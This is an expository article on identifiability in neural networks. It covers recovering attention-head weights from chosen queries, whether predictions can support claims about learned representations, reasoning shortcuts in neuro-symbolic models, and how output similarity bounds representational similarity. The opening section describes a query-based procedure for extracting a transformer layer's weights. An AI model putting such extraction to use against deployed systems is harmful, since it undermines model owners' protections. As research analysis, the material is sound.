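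*Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (Kim and Kim, 2026) studies the attention step of a transformer. The input is a sequence of *d*-dimensional vectors, which several attention heads process in parallel. Each head has a *d* × *d* matrix *W* and a vector *v*. It gives each vector *x* in the sequence the score *x*ᵀ*Wq*, where *q* is the last vector. It converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one and returns the weighted average of the values *x*ᵀ*v*. The learner chooses the sequences and sees only the sum of the heads' outputs.

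Some details are impossible to recover from these sums. A transformer normally stores *W* as a product of two matrices, and different matrices can give the same product. Two heads with the same *W* behave like a single head whose vector is the sum of theirs. Kim and Kim therefore merge such heads, drop any merged head whose vector is zero, and aim to recover the remaining pairs (*W*, *v*) in any order.

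To separate the heads, the learner chooses vectors *u* and *q* and submits *q* + *u* followed by *m* copies of *q*. Let *r* be the exponential of *u*ᵀ*Wq*, and let *c* = *u*ᵀ*v*. A head gives the first vector the weight *r*/(*m* + *r*), and that vector's value exceeds the others' by *c*. Compared with the output for *q* alone, the head therefore adds

*cr*/(*m* + *r*).

With one head, two values of *m* are enough to determine *r* and *c*. If the increases are 2 for *m* = 1 and 1.5 for *m* = 2, the only solution is *r* = 2 and *c* = 3. With *H* heads, the increase is a sum of *H* such fractions, and 2*H* values of *m* determine all the pairs (*r*, *c*).

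The learner repeats this for many choices of *u* and *q*, and must work out which pairs belong to the same head. It does this by also testing sums of the chosen vectors, because a head's score for *u*₁ + *u*₂ is the sum of its scores for *u*₁ and *u*₂, while scores from different heads almost never add up this way. It then solves linear equations for every *W* and *v*.

When the learner knows *H*, the procedure takes exactly 4*Hd*² − 2*H* + 1 queries and succeeds with probability one over its random choices. Eight heads with *d* = 64 contain 33,280 numbers and require 131,057 queries. The theorem lets the learner query sequences of arbitrary real vectors, whereas users of a language model can usually submit only tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Kim and Kim extend the result to a one-layer transformer that also has a ReLU layer. Under further conditions, they construct a transformer with the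 same outputs, but its ReLU layer may be more than twice as wide as the original's.

The theorem also assumes exact outputs and exact arithmetic. With outputs accurate to 180 digits, the procedure recovered every head in all the tests. Kim and Kim then rounded only the outputs to the usual 64-bit format, which keeps about 16 digits. With *d* = 3, the procedure succeeded in 99 of 100 runs for two heads, one of 100 for four heads and none for eight.

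## Why the same outputs can come from different internal concepts

Methods that recover a network's weights from its outputs assume a known architecture and often exact outputs. Claims about what a network has learned usually rest on less information. For example, the claim that a bird classifier "has learned to ignore the background" describes the classifier's representation, but often the only evidence for it is that the classifier's predictions are good. In *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, Vasileios Sevetlidis works out when predictions can support such a claim.

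### What a predictor determines

As before, the predictor is *c* ∘ *h*, a representation *h* followed by a head *c*. The criterion also requires a class of admissible pairs (*h*, *c*), the pairs we regard as possible. A fiber is the set of all admissible pairs with the same predictor. Two predictors count as the same if they agree except on a set of inputs with probability zero.

Consider some property of *h*, such as giving the same vector for an image and its mirror image. The predictor determines this property if knowing the predictor is enough to know whether *h* has it. This is true exactly when, in each fiber, either every pair's *h* has the property or none does.

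To prove this, first suppose a rule exists. Two pairs in the same fiber have the same predictor, and the rule uses only the predictor, so the pairs must agree on whether *h* has the property. Conversely, suppose the pairs in each fiber agree. Given a predictor, we can choose any admissible pair that produces it and check whether its *h* has the property. This is a valid rule because every choice of pair gives the same result.

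The theorem nearly restates its definitions, and the same reasoning applies to any identification problem. It is mainly useful for refuting claims, since a single fiber containing two pairs that disagree is enough. The training loss determines even less than the predictor does, because different predictors can have the same average loss. The loss therefore can't determine any property that the predictor leaves undetermined.

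### A coordinate that the head ignores

There is a standard way to construct two pairs that disagree. Take any pair (*h*, *c*) and any function *q* of the input, and define

*h*′(*x*) = (*h*(*x*), *q*(*x*)) and *c*′(*u*, *v*) = *c*(*u*).

The new representation contains everything in the old one plus *q*(*x*), and the new head does not use *q*(*x*). So *c*′(*h*′(*x*)) = *c*(*h*(*x*)) for every input, and the predictor is unchanged. For example, in the parity network that also stores the last symbol, *q* is the last symbol. Different choices of *q* give counterexamples to different claims about the representation.

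| Claim about *h* | A choice of *q* that makes it false for *h*′ |
|---|---|
| It is compressed | Many numbers that vary independently |
| It is invariant to mirroring | A number that changes when the image is mirrored |
| It contains no information about the background | The type of background |
| A probe cannot decode whether a face has glasses | A number that records whether it has glasses |

The argument applies whenever the admissible class includes the enlarged pair. For the same reason, a successful probe does not by itself establish what the head uses, so probing studies need controls.

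Sevetlidis applied the construction to trained image classifiers. Researchers use effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions in which the activations vary, as a measure of compression. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, appending 128 random numbers to the representation raised the representation's effective rank from 15.9 to 38.7 without changing any prediction.

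Another network learned to detect smiles in CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities. Appending the correct label for any of 39 other attributes to its representation guaranteed that a probe could recover that attribute perfectly. But even before any label was appended, the probe scored 0.95 for whether the person was male and 0.97 for glasses, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The training labels covered only smiles, so the representation contained much more information than the task required. Some of this information may have come from earlier training, because the network started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large general collection of images.

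Human annotators supplied the labels in the CelebA test. A network that receives only pixels can append *q* only if it can compute *q* from them, so this example requires an admissible class whose networks may receive annotations as input.

### Equal accuracy on Waterbirds

Sevetlidis also compared networks that had learned different representations. The Waterbirds dataset contains images of waterbirds and landbirds against backgrounds of water or land. The task is to name the type of bird, and the background is a nuisance variable, which means the answer should not depend on it.

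All the networks had the same pretrained architecture and a linear head. Some had ordinary training. Others had a bottleneck that limits the representation, a variational bottleneck that penalises information about the input, a penalty for changing the representation when the image is altered, or a contrastive objective that draws together images with the same label. Sevetlidis ran each method ten times and, for each run, chose the settings whose validation accuracy and loss came closest to those of the ordinary run with the same random seed. Sevetlidis then trained a probe to predict the background from the frozen representation.

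| Training method | Test accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) | Background probe (%) | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.7 | 59.0 | 88.7 | 35.7 |
| Bottleneck | 88.3 | 55.2 | 82.1 | 1.9 |
| Variational bottleneck | 88.8 | 54.5 | 85.5 | 1.8 |
| Invariance penalty | 89.0 | 63.1 | 89.3 | 20.8 |
| Contrastive | 88.8 | 60.0 | 89.3 | 18.7 |

The methods differ by at most 1.3 points in test accuracy, but their effective ranks range from below 2 to almost 36. None of them removed the background, which a probe would guess correctly half the time by chance. Another method used adversarial training specifically to remove the background, but it lowered the probe's accuracy by only 0.4 points, even though it lowered the effective rank by 32.

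This experiment does not test the criterion itself, because the networks do not have identical predictors. Networks with equal accuracy can make mistakes on different images, and the worst-group column, which gives accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background, suggests that these networks do. However, the standard deviation across runs of the same method is 8 to 12 points, which is too large to rank the methods. The result supports the more limited conclusion that accuracy and loss are not enough to determine how compressed a representation is or how much information it contains about the background.

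Some other comparisons use networks whose predictions match more closely. In each of three pairs of networks trained on coloured digits, the two networks disagreed on fewer than 2% of predictions. Their representations were similar but not the same, scoring between 0.86 and 0.89 on a measure that equals 1 when two representations differ only by rotation and rescaling.

### Training does not choose at random

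Someone has to add an unused coordinate to a network deliberately. Gradient training starts from particular weights and moves towards some solutions rather than others, so the pairs that disprove a claim may never arise in practice. Sevetlidis accepts this. The criterion is relative to the admissible class, so a property that varies within a fiber of a large class may be constant within the fibers of a smaller one.

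One such restriction is to allow only heads that never give the same output for two different vectors. The representation is then the same for an image and its mirror image exactly when the prediction is the same, so we can check invariance by comparing predictions. This restriction is severe, because if the network outputs only yes or no, its representation can take only two values. Milder restrictions also help. An architecture can guarantee invariance, and in some families of models, two models with equal outputs have representations that differ by at most a linear transformation.

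Training can also be treated as a rule that selects one pair from each fiber. The predictor and the rule together then determine every property of the selected representation, but this only helps if we know what training selects. On Waterbirds, ordinary training did not select the compressed representations that would have done the task equally well. The degree of compression also varied, with effective rank having a standard deviation of 19 across the ten runs.

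Anyone with access to the activations can instead measure the property directly. The evidence is then the activations rather than the predictor, so the criterion doesn't rule out identifying the property.

### Concepts combined by a known rule

In the augmentation argument, the head can change along with the representation, but in some systems the head is fixed. In a neuro-symbolic predictor, a network called the concept extractor identifies named concepts in the input, and a fixed logical rule computes the label from them. The training data usually include the final labels but not the concepts. The rule specifies which concepts there are and how they combine, so the representation cannot include an unused coordinate.

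A network can produce the right outputs from the wrong concepts. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that reports a red light whenever it sees a pedestrian always makes the right decision about stopping. If engineers reuse its concepts in an ambulance that is allowed to pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance may drive at pedestrians. Marconato and colleagues call a solution a reasoning shortcut if it fits the training labels as well as possible but uses the wrong concepts.

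The smallest example has two binary digits, *a* and *b*. The label is *a* XOR *b*, which is 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they are equal. Suppose the extractor reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0. Two digits that differ still differ after both are flipped, and two equal digits are still equal. The label is therefore correct for all four possible pairs, so even unlimited data would not reveal the error.

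If the extractor processes both digits together, its reading of the first digit can depend on the second. For each of the four pairs, it can then output either of the two pairs with the same label. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* calculates that this gives 2^4 = 16 readings that fit all the data, 15 of which are shortcuts. With a shared extractor, which applies the same network to each digit separately, the only shortcut is the flip.

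The XOR of several digits is the parity of the number of 1s. Flipping all *n* digits changes the number of 1s from *k* to *n* − *k*, which has the same parity as *k* only if *n* is even. With three digits, the flip makes every label wrong, so no shortcut remains for a shared extractor.

If the label is instead the sum *a* + *b* and all pairs occur, a shared extractor has only one solution. The pair (0, 0) has the label 0, so the extractor must read a 0 as 0. The pair (1, 1) has the label 2, so it must read a 1 as 1. But if the training data contain only the pair (0, 1), the label is always 1, and an extractor that swaps the two digits is always right. More images of that pair would not rule out the swap, but a single image of (0, 0) would. The ambiguous training strings for parity and last bit had the same problem.

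With the digits 0 to 9, the number of readings that fit the training data depends on both the pairs and their labels. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* gives the example of a training set with only two pairs of handwritten digits: 4 and 5, labeled with the sum 9, and 3 and 2, labeled with the sum 5. Ignoring the sums, a shared extractor could read these four digits in 10,000 ways.

| Training data | Readings that fit |
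|---|---|
| 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5 | 60 |
| The same pairs, also labelled by whether the first digit is larger | 15 |
| The same pairs, also labelled with their product | 4 |
| The sums of the original pairs, together with 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 | 1 |

In the third row, the sum and product together leave more than one reading, because swapping 4 and 5 changes neither their sum nor their product, and the same is true of 2 and 3. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* incorrectly states that they leave only the true reading. The last row does leave only one reading, because two 5s with a sum of 10 force the extractor to read a 5 correctly, which determines the other three digits.

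### When the true concepts are the only solution

The general theory extends this counting. It assumes that each input has definite true concepts and that each combination of concepts has exactly one label. A reading α maps each combination of true concepts to the combination that the extractor reports. The number of shortcuts is the number of learnable readings α such that

rule(α(*g*)) = rule(*g*) for every combination *g* in the training data,

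minus one for the true reading. The count can fall if the rule becomes more specific, if the data include more combinations, or if the architecture allows fewer readings. An additional training objective can also exclude some of them.

Suppose the extractor is unrestricted and the data contain every combination of concepts. If *M* combinations share a label, the extractor can map each of them to any of the *M*, so they multiply the number of possible readings by *M*^*M*. For the XOR of three binary digits, each label has four combinations, which gives 4^4 · 4^4 = 65,536 readings. The true reading is unique only if every label comes from a single combination, which is rare in practice because there are usually far more combinations than labels.

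This count covers only readings that report one combination for each input. Extractors output probabilities, so they can also divide probability among several combinations. With the usual probabilistic rules, any mixture of readings that fit also fits, so if there are two solutions, there are infinitely many. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* gives a condition under which these mixtures add no new shortcuts. If an extractor divides its probability between two combinations with different labels, the rule must give its most probable label a lower probability than it would for the better of the two combinations alone. When this condition holds, the count of shortcuts is zero and data is unlimited, every model that makes the training labels as probable as possible has the true concepts.

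Wang and colleagues give a PAC guarantee for learning shared extractors from finite data. It applies to inputs that consist of *k* parts drawn independently from the same distribution, such as *k* handwritten digits. The rule must give different labels to (*c*, ..., *c*) and (*c*′, ..., *c*′) whenever *c* and *c*′ differ. The sum meets this condition, but the XOR of two digits does not, because (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same label.

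The test works because, with parts drawn in this way, the same digit sometimes appears in all *k* places. Suppose that in a fraction *p* of single images, the extractor receives a *c* and misreads it as *c*′. In a fraction *p*^*k* of inputs, it then makes the same mistake in every place, and the label comes out wrong. The concept error is therefore at most a constant times the *k*-th root of the label error. With two digits and a label error of 1%, up to about 10% of the digits could be misread in this way. The number of examples needed to bring the concept error below ε grows roughly like 1/ε^*k*, so long inputs require many more examples. The guarantee does not cover data that contain only the pair (0, 1), where the same digit never appears in both places.

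A quicker test is to check for symmetries. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) proves that the true reading can be unique only if no valid reading turns into another when two concept values are swapped. XOR fails this test, but passing it does not guarantee a unique reading. Suppose two concepts take the values 0, 1 and 2, and the label is the remainder of *b* − *a* after division by three. Swapping any two values changes some labels, so the task passes the test. But replacing 0 with 1, 1 with 2 and 2 with 0 changes no labels, so the task still has a shortcut.

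### How well the remedies work

Training may not find a shortcut even when one exists, so Marconato and colleagues measured how often it does. They trained models with three methods of combining neural networks and logic: DeepProbLog, which uses probabilistic logic; the semantic loss, which penalises outputs that break the rule; and logic tensor networks, which use degrees of truth. The tasks were the XOR of three bits and the sum of two handwritten digits, and the training data contained every combination. For each method and task, they collected 30 models that fitted the labels almost perfectly.

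On the XOR task, all the models learned a shortcut. On the addition task, 96.7% of the DeepProbLog models, 82.9% of the semantic loss models and 100% of the logic tensor networks did. When the researchers changed the extractors to process each concept separately, no model learned a shortcut on either task. The XOR result depends on using three bits, because with two bits a shared extractor could still learn to swap 0 and 1.

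Separate processing is less effective when combinations are missing from the data. In a second experiment, the models saw only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. An extractor could then swap even digits for odd ones and still get the sums right, since 4 + 8 and 5 + 7, for example, both equal 12. All the extractors processed the digits separately, and the researchers tried three further remedies: some labels for the concepts themselves, an entropy term that encourages the model to use all concept values equally often, and a reconstruction term that trains the model to rebuild the image from its concepts and a record of the handwriting style. The table gives the F1 score for the digits, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls with both missed and false detections.

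| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic tensor networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Entropy | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Concept labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Entropy and concept labels | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

Without any remedy, the models misread almost every digit, although they scored between 85 and 99 on the sums. The failure of reconstruction makes sense, because it can only rule out readings that merge different digits. A reading that swaps digits one for one loses no information, so the model can still rebuild the image. Concept labels are guaranteed to work only if they cover every concept in every combination. With fewer labels, a flexible extractor can fit the labelled cases and still be wrong on the rest.

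A second task that uses the same concepts can replace concept labels. On another small set of digit pairs, models that learned only sums scored close to 0 on the digits, and models that learned only products scored between 38 and 78. Models that learned both scored at least 98 with every method. The swap of 4 and 5 shows that this success depends on which pairs are in the data.

Marconato and colleagues also tested DeepProbLog on real driving scenes, with 21 concepts and four possible actions. Without remedies, it scored 71.4 for the actions and 39.4 for the concepts. Training with concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5 but lowered the action score to 68.2. Shortcuts probably do not explain all of the remaining concept errors, since an extractor trained on the concept labels alone scored only 60.3 on the concepts. Some of the labels were also poor, especially for the concepts that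 decide whether the car can turn left.

When nobody has labelled the concepts, comparing several trained models can reveal that a concept is undetermined. If the true concepts are the only solution, all models that fit the output labels perfectly must agree on them, so disagreement shows that other solutions exist. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* describes bears, a method that trains five to ten concept extractors and rewards them for finding different solutions. In the driving example, one extractor might classify pedestrians as red lights and another might classify red lights as pedestrians, while all of them recognise green lights. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the extractors may all have learned the same shortcut.

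### When the network also learns the rule

Many models learn the rule as well as the concepts, so both the representation and the head can again vary. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) study this case in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*. The learned concepts have no names, so the researchers accept any solution whose concepts match the true ones after reordering them and renaming their values, provided the learned rule reverses these changes. Any other solution that fits the data is a joint reasoning shortcut.

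Under this definition, flipping both digits in the XOR task is no longer an error, because it only renames the values and the XOR rule works equally well with the new names. But for two digits and an unrestricted extractor, there are 160 joint shortcuts, compared with 15 shortcuts when the rule is known. In total, 168 combinations of a definite reading and a rule label every input correctly, and eight of them match the truth up to renaming.

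Bortolotti and colleagues illustrate the danger with a model that must predict whether the sum of two digits is odd. The training data include every combination of even and odd digits except an even digit followed by an odd one. A model can fit these data by converting each even digit to 0 and each odd digit to 1, then subtracting the second number from the first. This gives the correct label, 0 or 1, for every training pair, but it gives −1, which is not a valid label, when an even digit is followed by an odd one.

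A similar uniqueness theorem to the one for known rules holds when the model also learns the rule, with joint shortcuts in place of ordinary ones. In the experiments, however, the usual remedies often failed to meet the theorem's conditions, even when combined. Concept labels could make the extracted concepts accurate while the model still learned the wrong rule.

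## When equal outputs fix the representation

A predictor leaves its representation open when the head can ignore part of a vector or undo changes to it. For one very common kind of head this freedom is small, and a theorem describes it exactly. Language models and most classifiers have such a head. From the input *x*, the network computes an embedding *f*(*x*), a vector of *M* numbers. For each possible label *y*, which in a language model is a possible next token, it has an unembedding *g*(*y*), also of *M* numbers. The inner product of the two vectors is the label's logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

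*p*(*y*|*x*) = exp(*f*(*x*)·*g*(*y*)) / *Z*(*x*)

Here *Z*(*x*) is the sum of exp(*f*(*x*)·*g*(*y*′)) over all labels *y*′, so the probabilities add up to one.

### The linear identifiability theorem

Suppose two models of this kind have the same labels and the same *M*, and give every label the same probability on every input. Suppose also that the first model meets a diversity condition, which requires *M* + 1 labels for which the differences *g*(*y*ᵢ) − *g*(*y*₀) are linearly independent, and *M* + 1 inputs for which the differences *f*(*x*ᵢ) − *f*(*x*₀) are linearly independent. Then there is an invertible matrix *A* such that *f*(*x*) = *A f*′(*x*) for every input *x*, where *f*′ is the second model's embedding. Geoffrey Roeder, Luke Metz and Durk Kingma published a well-known version of this theorem in 2021.

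The proof, as Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, present it, takes the logarithm of the probabilities. The log-probability of *y* is *f*(*x*)·*g*(*y*) − log *Z*(*x*). Subtracting the log-probability of *y*₀ removes *Z*(*x*), and since the two models agree,

*f*(*x*)·(*g*(*y*ᵢ) − *g*(*y*₀)) = *f*′(*x*)·(*g*′(*y*ᵢ) − *g*′(*y*₀)).

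Let the *M* differences be the columns of a matrix *L* for the first model and *L*′ for the second. The *M* equations become *L*ᵀ*f*(*x*) = *L*′ᵀ*f*′(*x*). *L* is invertible by the diversity condition, so *f*(*x*) = *A f*′(*x*) with *A* = (*L*ᵀ)⁻¹*L*′ᵀ. *A* is also invertible, because its outputs include *M* linearly independent differences between embeddings.

The theorem implies that any weighted sum of the first model's activations is also a weighted sum of the second model's, so a linear probe can reach the same accuracy on both. But *A* can mix the coordinates, so a property that one unit represents in the first model may be spread over hundreds of units in the second. *A* can also change lengths and angles, so two inputs with similar embeddings in one model may have less similar embeddings in the other.

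The diversity condition rules out the unused coordinates from *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, since the unembeddings cannot differ along a coordinate that the head ignores. It also requires more labels than dimensions. GPT-2, an early language model, easily has enough, with about 50,000 tokens and an embedding of roughly a thousand numbers. A network that answers only yes or no has a single difference between unembeddings, so it can meet the condition only if the embedding dimension *M* is 1. In that case the theorem implies only that the log-odds of "yes" determine the embedding up to a constant factor.

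The theorem covers only the last representation before the logits. The two models can have different architectures, and their earlier layers can have nothing in common.

### Nearly equal outputs

The theorem also assumes exactly equal probabilities, which separate training runs practically never produce. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the usual measure of how far apart two models are. It is the average, over labels drawn from the first model, of the logarithm of the first model's probability divided by the second's, and it is zero only if the models agree.

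Even in the parity example, two networks can have different representations when the KL divergence between their outputs is small. Suppose each network represents a string by one number, the log-odds that it contains an even number of 1s. Network A computes 10 for every even string and −10 for every odd one. Network B does the same for strings that end in 0, but computes 20 and −20 for strings that end in 1. Both networks give the right answer a probability of more than 99.995% on every string, and the average KL divergence between them is at most about 0.0002 in either direction. But only network B's number also encodes the last symbol, in its absolute value. No linear map turns one representation into the other, although the two numbers have a correlation of 0.95.

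With more labels, even this correlation can disappear. Nielsen and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small while their embeddings stay fixed and linearly unrelated. A simple case of their construction has four labels and *M* = 2. In the first model, the four unembeddings have length ρ and point east, north, west and south, and each input's embedding is closest in direction to its own label's unembedding. The second model swaps the unembeddings of the west and south labels and turns the embeddings of those two classes to follow them.

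An invertible linear map sends opposite vectors to opposite vectors. In the original model, an east input and a west input can have opposite embeddings. After the swap, those embeddings are at right angles, so no such map connects the models. But as ρ grows, both models put almost all their probability on the same label. If an embedding has length 1 and points exactly east, the east label's probability is 90.7% at ρ = 3 and 99.98% at ρ = 9. The least likely wrong label still differs between the models, but the wrong labels' probabilities shrink so fast that this difference adds almost nothing to the KL divergence.

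Nielsen and colleagues simulated such pairs and compared the embeddings by their mean canonical correlation, which is 1 if the embeddings are linear transformations of each other.

| Length of unembeddings | KL divergence | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The construction also applies to the training loss. If each input has a single correct label, both models' loss approaches zero as ρ grows but never reaches it, because a softmax never gives a probability of exactly 1. So there is no best model for separate runs to converge to, and the theorem's premise fails for data labeled by a yes/no concept such as parity. Text is less extreme, since several next tokens are often plausible, but most of the vocabulary still has negligible probability at any given point.

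To look for the effect in trained networks, Nielsen and colleagues trained ten classifiers on CIFAR-10 with two-dimensional embeddings. The classes form clusters around the origin. Cats and dogs are neighbours in all ten runs, as are cars and trucks, but other neighbours change. Trucks lie between cars and ships in one run and between cars and horses in another. These two runs have almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, and the mean canonical correlation between them is 0.55.

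This result shows that equal performance does not guarantee similar representations, but it does not test the theorem about small KL divergence, because the divergence between the two runs is about 1.13, more than in any row of the table above. Two dimensions are also unusually few for ten classes; the usual version of the same network has 512. In two dimensions, the clusters have to line up around a circle, where each has only two neighbours.

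### Measures that do control the representation

The KL divergence fails here because it gives little weight to improbable labels. Nielsen and colleagues therefore define a distance based on log-probabilities, which differ greatly between one in a million and one in a billion. It rescales each label's log-probabilities by how much they vary across inputs, then measures how much the difference between the two models varies. It does the same with inputs and labels exchanged. For the pairs in the table, this distance stays at about 1.32 while the KL divergence falls almost to zero.

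If the distance is at most ε, then the dissimilarity between the representations, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2*M*ε, where M is the number of dimensions. This bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2*M), which is 0.25 for two dimensions and about 0.00065 for 768, the size of the smallest GPT-2. The two CIFAR-10 runs are about 1.55 apart, so the theorem doesn't limit how dissimilar their representations can be.

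The distance may still be useful when it is too large for the bound to be useful. Nielsen and colleagues trained networks on a synthetic task with two-dimensional inputs, using hidden layers of 16 to 256 units and 20 random seeds for each width. Among the networks that reached 90% accuracy, wider ones had smaller distances between runs and more similar representations, even at distances too large for the bound. This is some evidence that larger networks converge on similar solutions, but all the networks tested were small and the task was artificial.

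In a follow-up, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) use a simpler measure. They shift each model's logits to have a mean of zero on every input, then take the root mean square difference between the models. If this logit distance is small enough, the mean canonical correlation must be close to 1, provided the logits vary in all *M* directions.

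They also work out when a small KL divergence is enough. If both models give every label a probability of at least τ on every input, the squared logit distance is at most 4(ln τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ cannot exceed 1/50,000, so this factor is at least 23 million. At a KL divergence of 0.001, the bound therefore allows a squared logit distance of more than 23,000. A better analysis could not tighten the bound much, because its dependence on τ is the best possible up to logarithmic factors.

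This matters for distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher's outputs, usually by minimising the KL divergence between the two networks' output distributions. In experiments on synthetic data and two image datasets, Nielsen and colleagues found that students trained instead to match the logits had representations closer to the teacher's. On images with labelled attributes, linear probes also recovered the teacher's concepts better from these students. An engineer who finds a concept in a teacher's representation therefore cannot assume that an accurate student represents it too.

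### Stable representations and true ones

Even if training always led to the same representation, that representation could still be wrong. In *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) define stability and correctness separately, allowing a small error ε in both. The definitions refer to all the weight settings that minimise the expected loss, and to a group *H* of simple transformations, such as the invertible linear maps.

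A representation is statistically ε-nearly identifiable up to *H* if, for any two minimisers with representations *f* and *f*′, some *h* in *H* satisfies

‖*f*(*x*) − *h*(*f*′(*x*))‖ ≤ ε for almost every input *x*.

Structural near-identifiability requires true hidden variables *u*(*x*) behind the data. For every minimiser, some *h* in *H* must satisfy

‖*h*(*f*(*x*)) − *u*(*x*)‖ ≤ ε for almost every input *x*.

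If *H* consists of rigid motions (rotations, reflections and shifts), two representations that are each within ε of the truth are within 2ε of each other, so structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability. The converse is false, because an analyst who fits a straight line to unlimited data from a curve will get the same wrong answer every time. Similarly, networks can all learn the same reasoning shortcut instead of the true concepts.

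The linear theorem is a statistical result with ε = 0. To apply it to training, Nelson and colleagues need the loss to have a single best distribution. They therefore require every label to have positive probability on almost every input, a condition that parity labels violate.

### Inner layers

Interpretability researchers often study layers well before the last one. Nelson and colleagues extend identifiability to these layers under a condition on the rest of the network, the part that maps an inner layer's vectors to the output. This map must be bi-Lipschitz, which here means that it stretches or shrinks the distance between nearby vectors by a factor of at most 1 + *L*. If all minimisers compute the same outputs, the inner representation is nearly identifiable up to a rigid motion, with

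ε = *c* √(2*L* + *L*²) Δ.

Here Δ is the largest distance between any two vectors in the representation, and *c* depends only on the number of dimensions.

The proof builds a map between two models' inner layers by going forwards from the first model's inner layer to the output the models share, then backwards to the second model's inner layer. Each half changes distances by a factor of at most 1 + *L*, so the whole map changes them by a factor of at most (1 + *L*)². A theorem of geometry implies that a map that nearly preserves distances is close to a rigid motion.

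The constant *c* makes the guarantee weak. In three dimensions it is about 18.8, so ε is smaller than Δ only if *L* is below 0.0014. The rest of the network would have to preserve distances to within about 0.14%.

Inferring equal representations from equal outputs also requires the rest of the network, from the representation to the output, to be one-to-one. The representation then cannot contain information that the output lacks. Many classifiers don't meet this condition, including the smile detector whose representation also revealed whether a person wore glasses. The theorem suits autoencoders better because they are trained to compress an input into a short vector and reconstruct the input from it, which encourages the map from vector to output to be one-to-one.

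Nelson and colleagues' application of the theorem to language models also has a gap. They treat the last embedding as the common output, but two equivalent language models share that embedding only up to a linear map. If the inner layer is the last embedding, then *L* = 0, and the theorem would imply that the two models differ by at most a rigid motion. But stretching all the embeddings in one direction and shrinking the unembeddings to match changes no probability, so equivalent models can differ by more than a rigid motion. Measuring the distortion from the inner layer to the logits, which are the same in both models once centred, would close the gap.

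An experiment with small autoencoders supports the qualitative prediction. Nelson and colleagues trained pairs of autoencoders with two numbers in the compressed layer on handwritten digits, and varied how strongly the networks could distort distances. When the distortion was smaller, representations from different runs matched better after being aligned by a rigid motion, even though the less flexible networks reconstructed the images less accurately. The least flexible networks are linear, so their good agreement is not surprising.

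### What independent component analysis adds

A rigid or linear ambiguity still leaves single units without a fixed meaning. Independent component analysis (ICA) is a standard method for choosing the axes. It first rescales the representation to have the same variance in every direction, which reduces a linear ambiguity to a rotation. It then looks for the rotation that makes the coordinates as statistically independent as possible. If one rotation is clearly best, separate runs end up with the same axes, apart from their order and signs. Nelson and colleagues prove that a small initial error ε becomes at most *K*ε + *K*′ε² under ICA, for constants *K* and *K*′ that do not depend on ε.

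They measured how well pairs of trained models match after different transformations. One pair is two training runs of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Two pairs are masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of an image, and one of these pairs has models of different sizes. For the permutation column, they matched units one to one. For the rigid column, they also allowed an overall change of scale. For the ICA column, they matched units after running ICA on each model separately. Each entry is the average distance between matched vectors, divided by the largest distance between any two vectors in the representation.

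| Pair | Permutation | Rigid | Linear | ICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| Masked autoencoders, first pair | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 | 0.145 |
| Masked autoencoders, second pair | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.048 | 0.175 |
| ResNet-18 image classifier | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 | 0.312 |

Nelson and colleagues describe the linear alignment of the language models as excellent, but an error of 0.131 is hard to interpret. A few unusual inputs can make the largest distance much greater than a typical one, which makes every error look small. The table also lacks a useful baseline, the error from always guessing the average vector. An error of 0.131 leaves roughly 5% of the variance unexplained if a typical vector lies 0.6 units from the average on this scale, but about 43% if it lies 0.2 units away.

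The errors were also measured on the data used to fit the transformations, so they may be too low. Permutations are a special case of rigid maps, which are a special case of linear maps, so each broader class should always do at least about as well as the narrower one. The table can still show how much the extra freedom helps. For Pythia-160M, a linear map removes 40% of the permutation error, compared with 54% for the classifier and about 80% for the masked autoencoders. The language models therefore gain least, even though the linear theorem applies to them most directly. "Excellent" is too strong, although the two runs clearly share some linear structure.

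ICA recovers part of the match without comparing the models. It closes 59% of the gap between the permutation error and the rigid error for the first pair of autoencoders, but 25% for Pythia-160M, so most of the ambiguity in the language model's axes remains.

ICA can recover the true hidden variables under stronger assumptions. The variables must be independent and non-Gaussian, the process that turns them into data must roughly preserve distances, and the autoencoder must reconstruct its input perfectly. Nelson and colleagues tested this on four image datasets with known factors such as colour and position. Ordinary autoencoders averaged 0.39 without ICA and 0.65 with it on a score for whether each learned number encodes only one factor. The best of three specialised methods averaged 0.59. These are best-case figures because the researchers also used the true factors to select the training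 settings.

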